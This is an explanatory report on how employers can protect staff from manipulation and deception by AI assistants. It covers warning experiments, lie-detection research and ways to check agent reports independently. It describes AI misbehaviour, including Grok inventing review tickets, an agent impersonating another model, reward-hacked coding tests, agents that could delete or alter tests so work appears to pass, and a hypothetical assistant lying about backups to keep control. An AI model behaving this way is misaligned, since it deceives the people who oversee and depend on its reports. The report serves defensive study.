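These results come from almost ideal conditions. The researchers had the adviser plan its tactic and motive before each reply, and they took the tags straight from that plan. A workplace tool would usually have to infer them from the text. When the researchers tried this, two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored no higher than 0.11 against their labels, so the researchers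 gave up on that approach. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of alert than to what a company could expect from one today.

AI Watchdog's classifier did much better, agreeing with the script on about 80% of replies. But its task was easier because the manipulation in that experiment was fairly blatant. Two human coders who checked a sample for manipulation had an agreement score of 0.78. Automatic alerts may therefore work for obvious flattery or favouritism well before they work for subtle pressure.

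A simpler tool might still achieve much of DISARM's benefit. The researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only as a package, so the notice that the chatbot might be manipulative could have produced most of the benefit. If so, accurate tags would matter less. An experiment that gave some people only the notice could test this.

### What could explain the different results

The table compares the main results. Shifts are in points on a 100-point scale.

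| Experiment | Protection | Participants | Outcome | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Short warning before the conversation | 3,208 | Shift in political views | Varied by topic | 48.1% smaller shift |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label | 1,500 in three groups | Shift in policy views | 12.6 points | 13.1 points (not significant) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label, purpose and instructions | Same experiment | Shift in policy views | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
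| Gallegos and colleagues | AI label on a written message | 1,601 in three groups | Shift in policy views | 9.7 points on average across all groups | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | 2,012 in five groups | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% (not significant) |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Warning about a biased writing assistant | 2,582 in two experiments | Shift in views on social issues | Moved towards the AI's position | No reduction |
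| Fan and colleagues | Role-play lesson | 274 | Paid money or chose the target hotel | Varied by scenario | 42% lower odds |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Advance briefing | 150 in five groups | Followed manipulative advice | 71.7% | 60.0% (not significant) |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Dismissible alerts | Same experiment | Followed manipulative advice | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Smith and colleagues | Live disclosure of tactics and motives | 488 | Shift towards a harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

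Sample size explains part of the apparent conflict between advance warnings that worked and advance briefings that didn't. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who read the briefing complied 11.7 percentage points less often than the control group, but each group had only 30 people, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A larger experiment might have found a clear benefit.

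Nor did the experiment show that alerts are better than briefings. The two groups differed by 60.0 − 53.7 = 6.3 points, and their standard deviations were 19.5 and 20.9. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√((19.5² + 20.9²) / 30) ≈ 5.2 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of the briefing to about 17 in favour of the alerts. An employer shouldn't replace its briefings with alerts on this evidence alone.

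Timing may still matter. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before a single conversation in which the AI argued throughout. The AI Watchdog briefing had to remain effective through 28 replies, most of them ordinary help, while the alerts appeared when people needed them. Most workplace training would take place much longer before employees needed it than even that briefing did. None of these experiments tested whether a warning or lesson still worked the next day or months later.

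Labels did so little because telling people that a chatbot is an AI gives them no reason to reconsider its arguments, whereas warning them that it may be trying to persuade them does. More detail does not always help. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, also telling people which side the AI was on had no detectable additional effect. The content of the warning can't explain every failure either, because Salvi and colleagues' warning failed even though it told people that the chatbot would promote certain books.

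The book buyers may have had too little else to rely on if they distrusted the chatbot. Someone who distrusts an AI's political argument can keep their existing opinion, but these readers were choosing unfamiliar books and had little information beyond what the chatbot gave them. In the Paris experiment, people could check the hotels' ratings, and far fewer of those who received dismissible alerts chose the worse hotel. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a warning will protect staff better when they also have a source of facts that the assistant doesn't control.

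The size of the effect may also depend on what researchers measured. The largest reductions were in what people reported believing. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded, so part of the apparent protection could be a change in what people were willing to report. Effects on people's choices are harder to explain this way, and they were generally smaller. Dismissible alerts reduced compliance by a quarter (18.0 / 71.7), and the warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by less than a tenth (5.7 / 61.2). But the experiments differed in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

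Results from one short session may also not hold over months of daily use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot subtly tried to persuade its users. Their political views barely changed, so a warning would have had little to prevent. Even without a warning, they were slightly more likely than a control group to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. However, the persuasion was deliberately restrained, and an assistant seeking one particular permission would not need to change anyone's political views.

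Warnings and disclosures could also become less effective with repeated use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to a disclosure and stop paying attention to it, and Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about repeated warnings. An employee who sees the same notice every morning may soon stop reading it.

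## Deception by AI systems and how staff should respond

Deception, whether by false statement or omission, is the hardest type of manipulation to notice. An employee who remembers a warning about AI persuasion can discount an assistant's arguments but still can't tell which of its claims are false. Watching the system more closely does little to help, so staff have to check its claims against other sources.

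### Why a good lie is hard to notice

An AI assistant can write "The backup finished at 2:14 this morning" whether or not a backup exists, so staff cannot tell from the wording alone whether the report is true.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that even a second AI system monitoring every message would struggle to catch such a statement unless it already knew the true answer. Employees are in a similar position, since they often ask the assistant because they don't know the answer.

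Omissions are even harder to detect, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. An AI system may report that a backup finished at 2:14 without mentioning that it left out the customer database. Anyone who checked the message would find it accurate.

### How well people detect human lies

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they were told.

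Those rates are even less useful where lies are rare. Suppose ten of an assistant's 100 reports are false and an employee judges them about as well as the people in these studies did. The employee would doubt about five of the false reports and 35 of the 90 true ones. Only about 12% of the doubted reports would be false, hardly better than the 10% expected if the employee picked reports at random.

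People may be even worse at detecting lies in everyday life than the 54% figure suggests. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) sets out truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers doubt. In an experiment, being asked whether a speaker is lying triggers that doubt. Levine argues that without a trigger, people catch almost no lies. For example, psychologists often have a research assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. An employee reading the AI assistant's two-hundredth status update is more like those participants than like someone asked to judge whether a speaker is lying.

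Levine considers believing people by default sensible where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm. In the example above, an employee who believed all 100 reports would be correct on 90, while one who judged each report by instinct would be correct on 60. Believing every report becomes a problem when one of the ten false ones supports an important decision.

According to Levine, suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Experiments by Stel and colleagues suggested that distrustful people rate truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, but Levine doubts this result because hundreds of other experiments show people doing slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. On either account, a course that only made staff more suspicious would not help them separate false reports from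 true ones.

Levine writes that people detect lies much better when they know the subject, can judge whether a claim is plausible and can check it against evidence. People also discover many lies this way outside the laboratory. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) reviews studies in which people recalled lies they had discovered. They had typically found out long afterwards, from physical evidence, another person, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew.

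People still believe that behaviour gives liars away. Sánchez and Masip asked 70 students how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Among those who described one particular lie, 19% mentioned evidence other than behaviour in their first answer and 73% did in their second. Even in the second answer, the students cited behaviour more often. A course therefore has to argue against a belief that staff probably already hold.

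### What lie-detection training achieves

Training people to detect lies has a modest effect. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations for lies but only 0.06 for truths.

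*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found 58% accuracy in telling lies from truths with training and 54% without, a difference of one correct judgement in every 25. Levine suspects that training mostly makes people more cynical, since the evidence also shows accuracy rising from 49% to 55% for lies but falling from 58% to 56% for truths.

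In 2005, Levine and colleagues tested whether lie-detection training works because of the cues it teaches, by teaching some people useless cues. Training in cues from earlier research did not improve accuracy. Training helped only when the researchers chose cues they had already found in the test recordings. Those trainees scored 58%, compared with 50% for untrained people and 56% for people taught the useless cues. Training in either those chosen cues or the useless ones made people call more statements lies.

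Lie-detection training works better when it focuses on what people say rather than how they look or sound. Hauch and colleagues found larger effects for courses on verbal content. Levine describes a randomised trial at international airports, in which security agents trained for two weeks to catch mock passengers with a false story. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while those who used an active method based on what passengers said caught about two-thirds.

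The airport result supports training staff to examine what is claimed rather than how it is said. The result may not fully apply to AI systems, because a lying passenger has to invent answers under pressure, while an AI system can produce a fluent, consistent answer to almost any question.

### Why familiar cues do not apply to AI text

Most popular cues for spotting lies are of little use even with human speakers. Levine's review found only two that distinguished lies from truths consistently across meta-analyses, a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils, and both effects were small. In 32 studies, liars and truth-tellers made practically the same amount of eye contact. Written messages from an AI system contain none of these cues.

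Liars also tend to give fewer details and sound less certain, and both of these weak cues could in principle appear in text. But an AI system can easily add details and sound certain about things it has never checked. That certainty may mislead readers. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, and a fluent assistant rarely seems incompetent.

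Software that looks for dishonest wording has similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that an automated lie detector classified them as truthful. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reported that a language model used to judge statements often accepted deceptive ones because their tone was honest or they were consistent. Asking a second AI system whether the first one sounds honest is therefore a poor check. A second system is more useful if it can examine the facts, for example by opening the backup and listing its contents.

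### How well people spot false statements by AI

Recent experiments have found similar accuracy when people judge AI answers they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The 25 people who saw only the problem and the answer were right 53.8% of the time. They accepted 61% of the correct answers and rejected about 47% of the wrong ones, almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's figures for truths and lies.

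With so few people, the close match may be a coincidence. The wrong answers were also ordinary errors, not deliberate deceptions. But the result suggests that people who lack the knowledge to check an answer gain little from examining it closely.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to spot deceptive behaviour by AI systems in three sets of examples. Individual raters were right 77.8% and 73.3% of the time on two sets, but only 43.8% on the third, SHADE-Arena, which concerns sabotage by AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 81.7%, 81.7% and 57.8% on the same sets. These results can't be compared directly with the 54% average on ordinary lie-detection tests because the tasks differ too much.

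The pattern of mistakes is more useful to an employer than the scores. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations, which is the kind an employee supervising a technical agent has to worry about. Staff with expert knowledge might do better than these raters, but they might also do worse in ordinary work, where nobody has told them to look for deception.

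Staff also cannot defer to an AI checker just because it seems confident. On the deception examples, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Across the whole study, on the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers helped people significantly when the model was right but not when it was wrong.

An explanation can make a false claim more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The deception was weaker when an explanation's logic was invalid, because people found it less credible. The researchers therefore recommend teaching logical reasoning.

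Such lessons would catch only some lies. An assistant might write, "The backup covers every system, and payroll is one of our systems, so payroll has a backup." The logic is valid, but the employee still has to check whether the backup covers every system.

### Deception, honest error and confident guessing

A false statement from an AI system is not always deceptive. The system may have misread its information, or had none and guessed confidently. The table applies this to the message "The backup finished at 2:14", sent when the backup had failed.

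| Cause | What happened | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The assistant read the previous day's log by mistake. | Correct the fault and warn others who rely on the same reports. |
| Confident guess | The assistant never opened a log and described what usually happens. | Look for other claims without evidence, and make the assistant link each report to a record. |
| Deception | The log showed a failure, and the assistant reported success so that it would keep control of the backups. | Restrict its access, preserve the records and re-examine its earlier work. |

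*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a system as deceptive when its output leads someone to a false belief and the person then acts on that belief in a way that serves the system's objectives. The definition doesn't require the system to have human-like intentions. The survey treats hallucination, in which a model generates nonsense or departs from its source material, as a separate problem that reflects a lack of ability and doesn't benefit the system.

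The boundary is less clear in practice. Users tend to prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, so a model trained on their approval may learn to guess, even without any plan to mislead anyone about backups.

The employee can't tell from the message which of the three cases applies and doesn't need to. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes a similar point about politicians. A politician who sincerely believes a false statement isn't lying, but a fact-checker can still show that the statement is false. In all three cases, the employee can start by checking the claim elsewhere before acting on it, saving the message and the result, and reporting any mismatch. People with access to the system's logs can then investigate the cause, starting with what information the system had when it wrote the message.

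### AI agents that misreport their work

Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, pose a particular problem because they report on their own work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from public sources. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok told users over several months that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, had entered an internal review queue, and gave them ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. No such system existed or was accessible to Grok. In another, a user asked an agent built on Moonshot's Kimi to start the Claude Opus model. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before admitting what had happened.

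*Scheming in the wild* classes both incidents as strategic deception. The Grok case could also be a long run of confident guesses about how an editing process normally works. Either way, the users would have been waiting for a review that didn't exist, and looking up a ticket number outside the chat could have revealed the problem.

AI systems have shown related behaviour in tests by developers and researchers. In one simulation, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a false approval. Dassanayake and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4 explicitly acknowledged manipulative intent while "reward-hacking" coding tests (earning a good score without properly doing the task).

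These cases don't show how often agents misreport their work. Public collections of such cases depend on someone noticing the falsehood and posting about it, so they probably overrepresent deceptions that are easy to spot.

### When an agent says that all tests pass

Software tests are small programs that run part of a product and compare the result with the correct one. Suppose an agent has rewritten part of an online shop's payment software and tells the release manager, "All tests pass." She can check much of this claim herself.

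| Check | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Rerun the tests on a clean copy of the software, on a machine the agent cannot change. | The agent never ran the tests, or some of them failed. |
| Compare the number of tests run and skipped with the last release. | The agent removed tests or switched them off. |
| Read what changed in the tests. | The agent altered a "correct" result to match a faulty one. |
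| Run the last release's tests on the new software. | The new tests are weaker than the old ones. |
| Read what changed in the product. | The software recognises a test and returns the expected answer without doing the work. |

For example, an AI system may truthfully report that "all tests pass" when the new release passed 409 tests and the last one passed 412. The three missing tests may have covered a feature the shop no longer offers, or they may have been failing when they were deleted. The manager can find out by reading the deleted tests and asking the colleague responsible for that part of the product.

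These checks work only if the agent doesn't control them. If the manager asks the agent to run the tests again, she gets another report from the agent, and running a script that it has rewritten may be no better. Instead of relying on the agent's summary, she should read the changes in the version-control system, which stores each version of the software. She should also make sure that the agent doesn't have permission to alter the stored versions.

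These checks could still miss an omission. Suppose the agent noticed that refunds issued at midnight go out twice. The fault is in old software that the agent did not change, and no test covers it. The agent reports only that all tests pass. The tests pass again when rerun, the number of tests is right, and every change looks reasonable.

To catch the fault, someone has to think of refunds without the agent prompting them. A company can make this more likely by having staff list, before work starts, what each release must handle correctly. The manager can also ask the person who deals with refunds what usually goes wrong, and release the software to a few customers first while a colleague compares payments with bank records. Any of these steps might reveal the double refund, but none is certain to.

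### What to teach staff to do

None of these studies taught people to check an AI agent's reports, so the following advice is an inference from them. It is less demanding than lie detection because staff don't have to judge whether the system is honest.

The employee first identifies the claims the decision depends on by asking of each one, "Would I decide differently if this were false?" An agent's report may contain thirty statements, only two of which affect the decision to release. The employee should check those two even if they sound routine.

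In borderline cases, staff can roughly estimate how much time they would lose on average by not checking a claim. If one claim in 50 is false and acting on a false one would take 20 hours to put right, the average loss is 20 / 50 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, so a reliable ten-minute check is worth making. If the damage would take only an hour to repair, the average loss is about a minute, and the check takes more time than it saves. But a deceptive system might learn which claims nobody checks, so staff should also check a few minor ones at unpredictable times.

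Next, the employee checks each important claim by a route that the system making the claim doesn't control, such as opening a file from the backup. A dashboard that displays whatever the assistant reports doesn't count, even though it looks like a separate source. Employees who don't know enough to check a claim should pass it to someone who does, which participants in Palod and colleagues' study could not do.

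The employee then asks what the report left out. Colleagues and records are the best places to start, because they may reveal something the system has no reason to mention. Asking the system directly, "Did you find any problem that you haven't listed?" can also help. A false "no" turns an omission into an explicit statement that investigators can later compare with the logs, but the question doesn't replace an outside check.

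Staff should report discrepancies even when they look like innocent mistakes. The report need only record the system's claim, the result of the check and the decision that depended on the claim. Staff should save the evidence before asking the system for an explanation, since a plausible excuse may persuade them to drop the matter.

A single error in an agent's account of its work seldom reveals its cause, but several together may. Suppose staff report ten errors, nine of which made the agent's work look better than it was. If errors were equally likely to go either way, nine or more out of ten would favour the agent only about 1% of the time (11 / 1,024). That result would justify an investigation but would not prove deception, because a model trained on approval may also guess in its own favour. Staff may also be quicker to notice failures that an agent hid than successes it forgot to mention,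 so they should report errors in both directions.

The company should also collect reports of possible deception that staff discover late. An employee who learns in March that the assistant wrongly reported January's backup as complete may see no point in saying so, or may be embarrassed at having believed it. The company should keep the assistant's old reports so that investigators can go back to them, and make clear that it won't punish anyone for having believed one.

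## Whether asking an AI for evidence or the other side protects people

Dassanayake and colleagues recommend asking an AI assistant for evidence and for the other side of the argument. Many employees will try these requests first because they take seconds and need no special access. But the requests protect people only if they are harder for a deceptive system to satisfy than for an honest one. For example, an employee who asks the assistant to prove that last night's backup worked gets only another message from the assistant, while restoring a file from the backup would test whether it worked.

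### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much harder it has to be. In odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if honest) / P(evidence if deceptive).

The last part, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often an honest system would produce the evidence with how often a deceptive one would. If both would produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change one's estimate of whether the system is honest.

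Suppose a release manager is 90% confident that her AI assistant's report of a successful backup is honest, which gives odds of 9 to 1. She asks for evidence, and the assistant sends a table of file names, sizes and times. An honest system could produce such a table 95% of the time, and a deceptive one 90% of the time, because it can invent a table as easily as a report. The new odds are 9 × 0.95 / 0.90 = 9.5, so her confidence should rise to 9.5 / 10.5, or about 90.5%.

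Suppose she restores a few files herself instead. Honest reports pass this check 95% of the time, but deceptive ones pass only 10%, when she happens to pick files the assistant did save. The odds become 9 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 85.5, and her confidence rises to about 98.8%.

The difference is even greater when the result is bad. The table starts from 90% confidence in each case.

| Test | Confidence after a good result | Confidence after a bad result |
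|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant for evidence | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| Checking outside the conversation | 98.8% | 33.3% |

Asking the AI repeatedly for evidence is a poor substitute for the outside check. One successful restore has the same effect as 42 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the table of files. Repeated answers from the same system may not be independent, because a system that invented the first table can make the next one match it.

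These probabilities are made up, but they show how asking for evidence could do harm. If the neat table makes the manager 99% sure, her confidence is further from the right level than it was before she asked.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users — and how to fight back* describes a study in which Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues observed professionals who questioned an AI model's answers during a realistic task. The participants, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

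The model defended its answer in three escalating stages. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, it produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with more logical argument and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model supplied large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement.

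According to Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, the consultants had checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and disagreed openly. It reports that all 132 attempts to validate an answer led to escalation. Skills4Good AI sells courses on checking AI output, so its account needs some caution. The number of consultants is also unclear. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, while Walsh describes 72 who attempted to validate the model's output. The smaller figure may therefore refer only to those who challenged the model.

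Walsh mentions no comparison group. The researchers would have needed similar conversations in which consultants carried on without objecting to be able to show that the challenges caused the escalation, because a model's replies might become longer and warmer in any long exchange. They would also have needed a group that checked the model's answers elsewhere before they could show that challenging it was worse than another approach. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave up a correct objection. The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to doubts, but much weaker evidence of how often those replies led people to a bad decision.

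Downes criticises the study for using a model from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, the model may have been defending a reasonable position, as a business student might. This second criticism is weaker than the first, because some of the study's researchers had earlier scored this kind of recommendation against a single correct answer.

### Newer models that give way

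A November 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London found nearly the opposite problem when it tested AI models on climate science. The best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that repeated challenges reduced accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models.

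Illingworth (2026) explains in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the researchers started with answers the models had got right, then disagreed, posed as experts or argued from invented evidence. Illingworth points out that the published results don't show how each of the 15 models behaved, and so tried the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which only ChatGPT gave way. That is a very small test, but it suggests that an employer can't assume its own assistant will behave like the average model.

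The two studies don't prove that models have changed from stubborn to compliant. An investment recommendation is more open to argument than a fact about the climate. The UNESCO researchers also pressed models to give up correct answers, while Randazzo and colleagues watched people question answers that were often wrong. Both studies are still evidence against asking "Are you sure?" and treating the reply as a test of the answer.

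Suppose that when someone objects, an assistant keeps two-thirds of its correct answers, roughly as in the UNESCO test, and 60% of its wrong ones, a figure invented for this example. An employee who was 90% confident in an answer before objecting should be about 91% confident if the assistant stands firm and 88% confident if it backs down. If the assistant defends every answer, right or wrong, the employee learns nothing from its firmness.

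Neither study involved a system that was trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive system could choose whichever response suited it, for example by conceding a minor point to seem open-minded about the main one.

### When more evidence brings more false claims

Asking an AI system for evidence also invites it to do what makes it most persuasive. In AISI's largest persuasion project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade people. Some models had to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, while others had to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models given a basic instruction had only to be as persuasive as possible.

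The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

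The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the combined system would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of evidence, whether or not it was true. In one part of the project, a model made slightly more inaccurate claims when told to use fabricated information than when told simply to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers detected no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion.

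Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is optimistic about such results. Stafford argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that this matters more than the psychological tricks critics fear. If evidence changes people's minds, good evidence ought to have an advantage.

Experiments in which the same AI systems argued either a true or a false case found no reliable advantage for the true one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case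 against it.

The same experiments give some support to Stafford's view. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments in favour, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. Telling the model to provide only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. An employer can give its AI assistant a similar standing instruction, which would probably help most with a system that had become careless about accuracy and least with one that was already failing to follow its instructions.

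In all these experiments, the request for evidence came from the researchers' instructions to the model, not from the people in the conversation. An employee who asks for proof directly might get a different kind of answer. But nothing in the results suggests that longer, more factual replies are safer, and an employee who asks for "more evidence" without saying what would count is asking for that kind of reply.

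### How rarely people ask

Few people demand proof from an AI system even when they know it may be manipulating them. The DISARM experiment, in which live alerts greatly reduced a manipulative adviser's influence, provides detailed evidence of this. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 replies from the 238 people who received the alerts, allowing more than one category per reply.

| What the person did | Share of replies |
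|---|---|
| Questioned the adviser's logic or consistency | 12.7% |
| Replied that the advice didn't fit their situation or values | 12.0% |
| Asked for something more specific or practical | 11.8% |
| Asked for another perspective | 5.5% |
| Gave an example that contradicted the adviser | 3.9% |
| Demanded sources or proof | 1.1% |

Twenty-one replies contained a demand for proof, so at least nine in ten people never made one. A course that recommends asking for evidence would therefore teach most staff something they don't already do. People who hadn't seen any alerts might ask even less often.

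Smith and colleagues also looked at whether people who resisted in certain ways changed their beliefs less. Those who spent more of their replies rebutting the adviser's claims moved slightly less towards its position (correlation −0.13), but rebuttal accounted for less than 2% of the variation between people. Demands for proof made up only about 4% of the replies in the rebuttal category, so the result provides almost no evidence about such demands in particular.

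Requests for another perspective were in a different category, grouped with refusals and requests for practical detail. This category also had a correlation of −0.13, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

Even the link with rebuttal doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, because people who were already unconvinced would naturally argue more. The adviser in DISARM also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, whereas GPT-4 pushed harder when the consultants objected. Objecting may have worked in DISARM partly because it made the adviser ease the pressure, which a real manipulator might not do.

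### What investigators ask suspects

Police interviewers face the same difficulty as the release manager, because a guilty suspect can answer questions too. Psychologists have developed ways of questioning people that are harder for liars than for honest people, which is what a high likelihood ratio requires.

One police interviewing technique is the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first learns the facts of the case. Without revealing them, the interviewer asks the suspect to describe what happened in their own words, and then asks about those facts. Suppose a witness saw the suspect in a shop. An innocent person usually mentions having been there, while a guilty one tends to avoid the subject or deny it, and so contradicts the witness. Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues tested the technique in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Each of 82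 police trainees interviewed a student who had or had not committed a mock theft. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85% of the cases correctly, compared with 56% for the others, who did about as well as people usually do at detecting lies.

The release manager could adapt this method. She first reads the backup log on the server and sees that the job skipped the customer database. She then asks the assistant, "Which systems did last night's backup include?" If it lists the database, she has caught a false statement.

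However, she already knew that the backup was incomplete, so she learns only about the assistant by asking. That makes the technique more useful to someone investigating a system than to an employee who only needs to know whether the data is safe. It also depends on the suspect not knowing what the interviewer knows. An assistant that can read the same log can give an answer that fits it, so investigators would need a record the assistant cannot see.

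A second method relies on details that someone could check. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher argued in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014) that liars want to give plenty of detail to seem honest but worry that investigators will check it, so they favour details that nobody can check. A truthful person is more likely to name a companion, mention a card payment or say where a camera might have recorded them. When the same researchers later told people beforehand that an interviewer might check their details, honest people offered more checkable details but liars did not, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

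AI systems may not avoid checkable details the way liars do. Grok invented ticket numbers for its users' edits, and someone who only counted checkable details would have found its account convincing. The method is still useful because a made-up ticket number is easy to expose, but it only helps people who look the number up.

### Explanations that are easy to check

An employee may ask an AI system to explain its reasoning instead of asking for records. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong, although asking for an explanation feels like a stricter test than accepting a bare answer. The explanations in those studies weren't deliberately deceptive, unlike the ones Danry and colleagues tested.

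In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues examined when explanations do help. They thought people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of working it out. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking the answer with the explanation took less effort than solving the maze.

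A maze suits this kind of help because anyone can see that a highlighted path runs into a wall. Much office work is harder to check. If an assistant recommends a supplier and explains its choice in three pages, the manager may have to redo the whole comparison to find a mistake. If it recommends paying an invoice and links to the signed order, she can compare the two amounts in a minute. She should ask for explanations she can check this easily, and the company can make them the standard format for the assistant's reports.

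Employees can also decide before seeing the AI's answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in some single decisions, making people commit to a judgement first or delaying the AI's recommendation has reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have. But three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might be violent. People who don't know enough to form a sound first judgement may have little basis for keeping it when the AI disagrees.

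### Thinking of the other side yourself

The advice to ask for the opposing case resembles a well-tested technique called considering the opposite, which Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston introduced in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Both sides usually became more convinced of their existing view, because they found fault only with the study they disliked. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but it helped to ask them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

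The technique can also weaken the influence of a number that someone else suggests. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The experts' estimates shifted towards that price, but less when the researchers first asked them for reasons it might be wrong.

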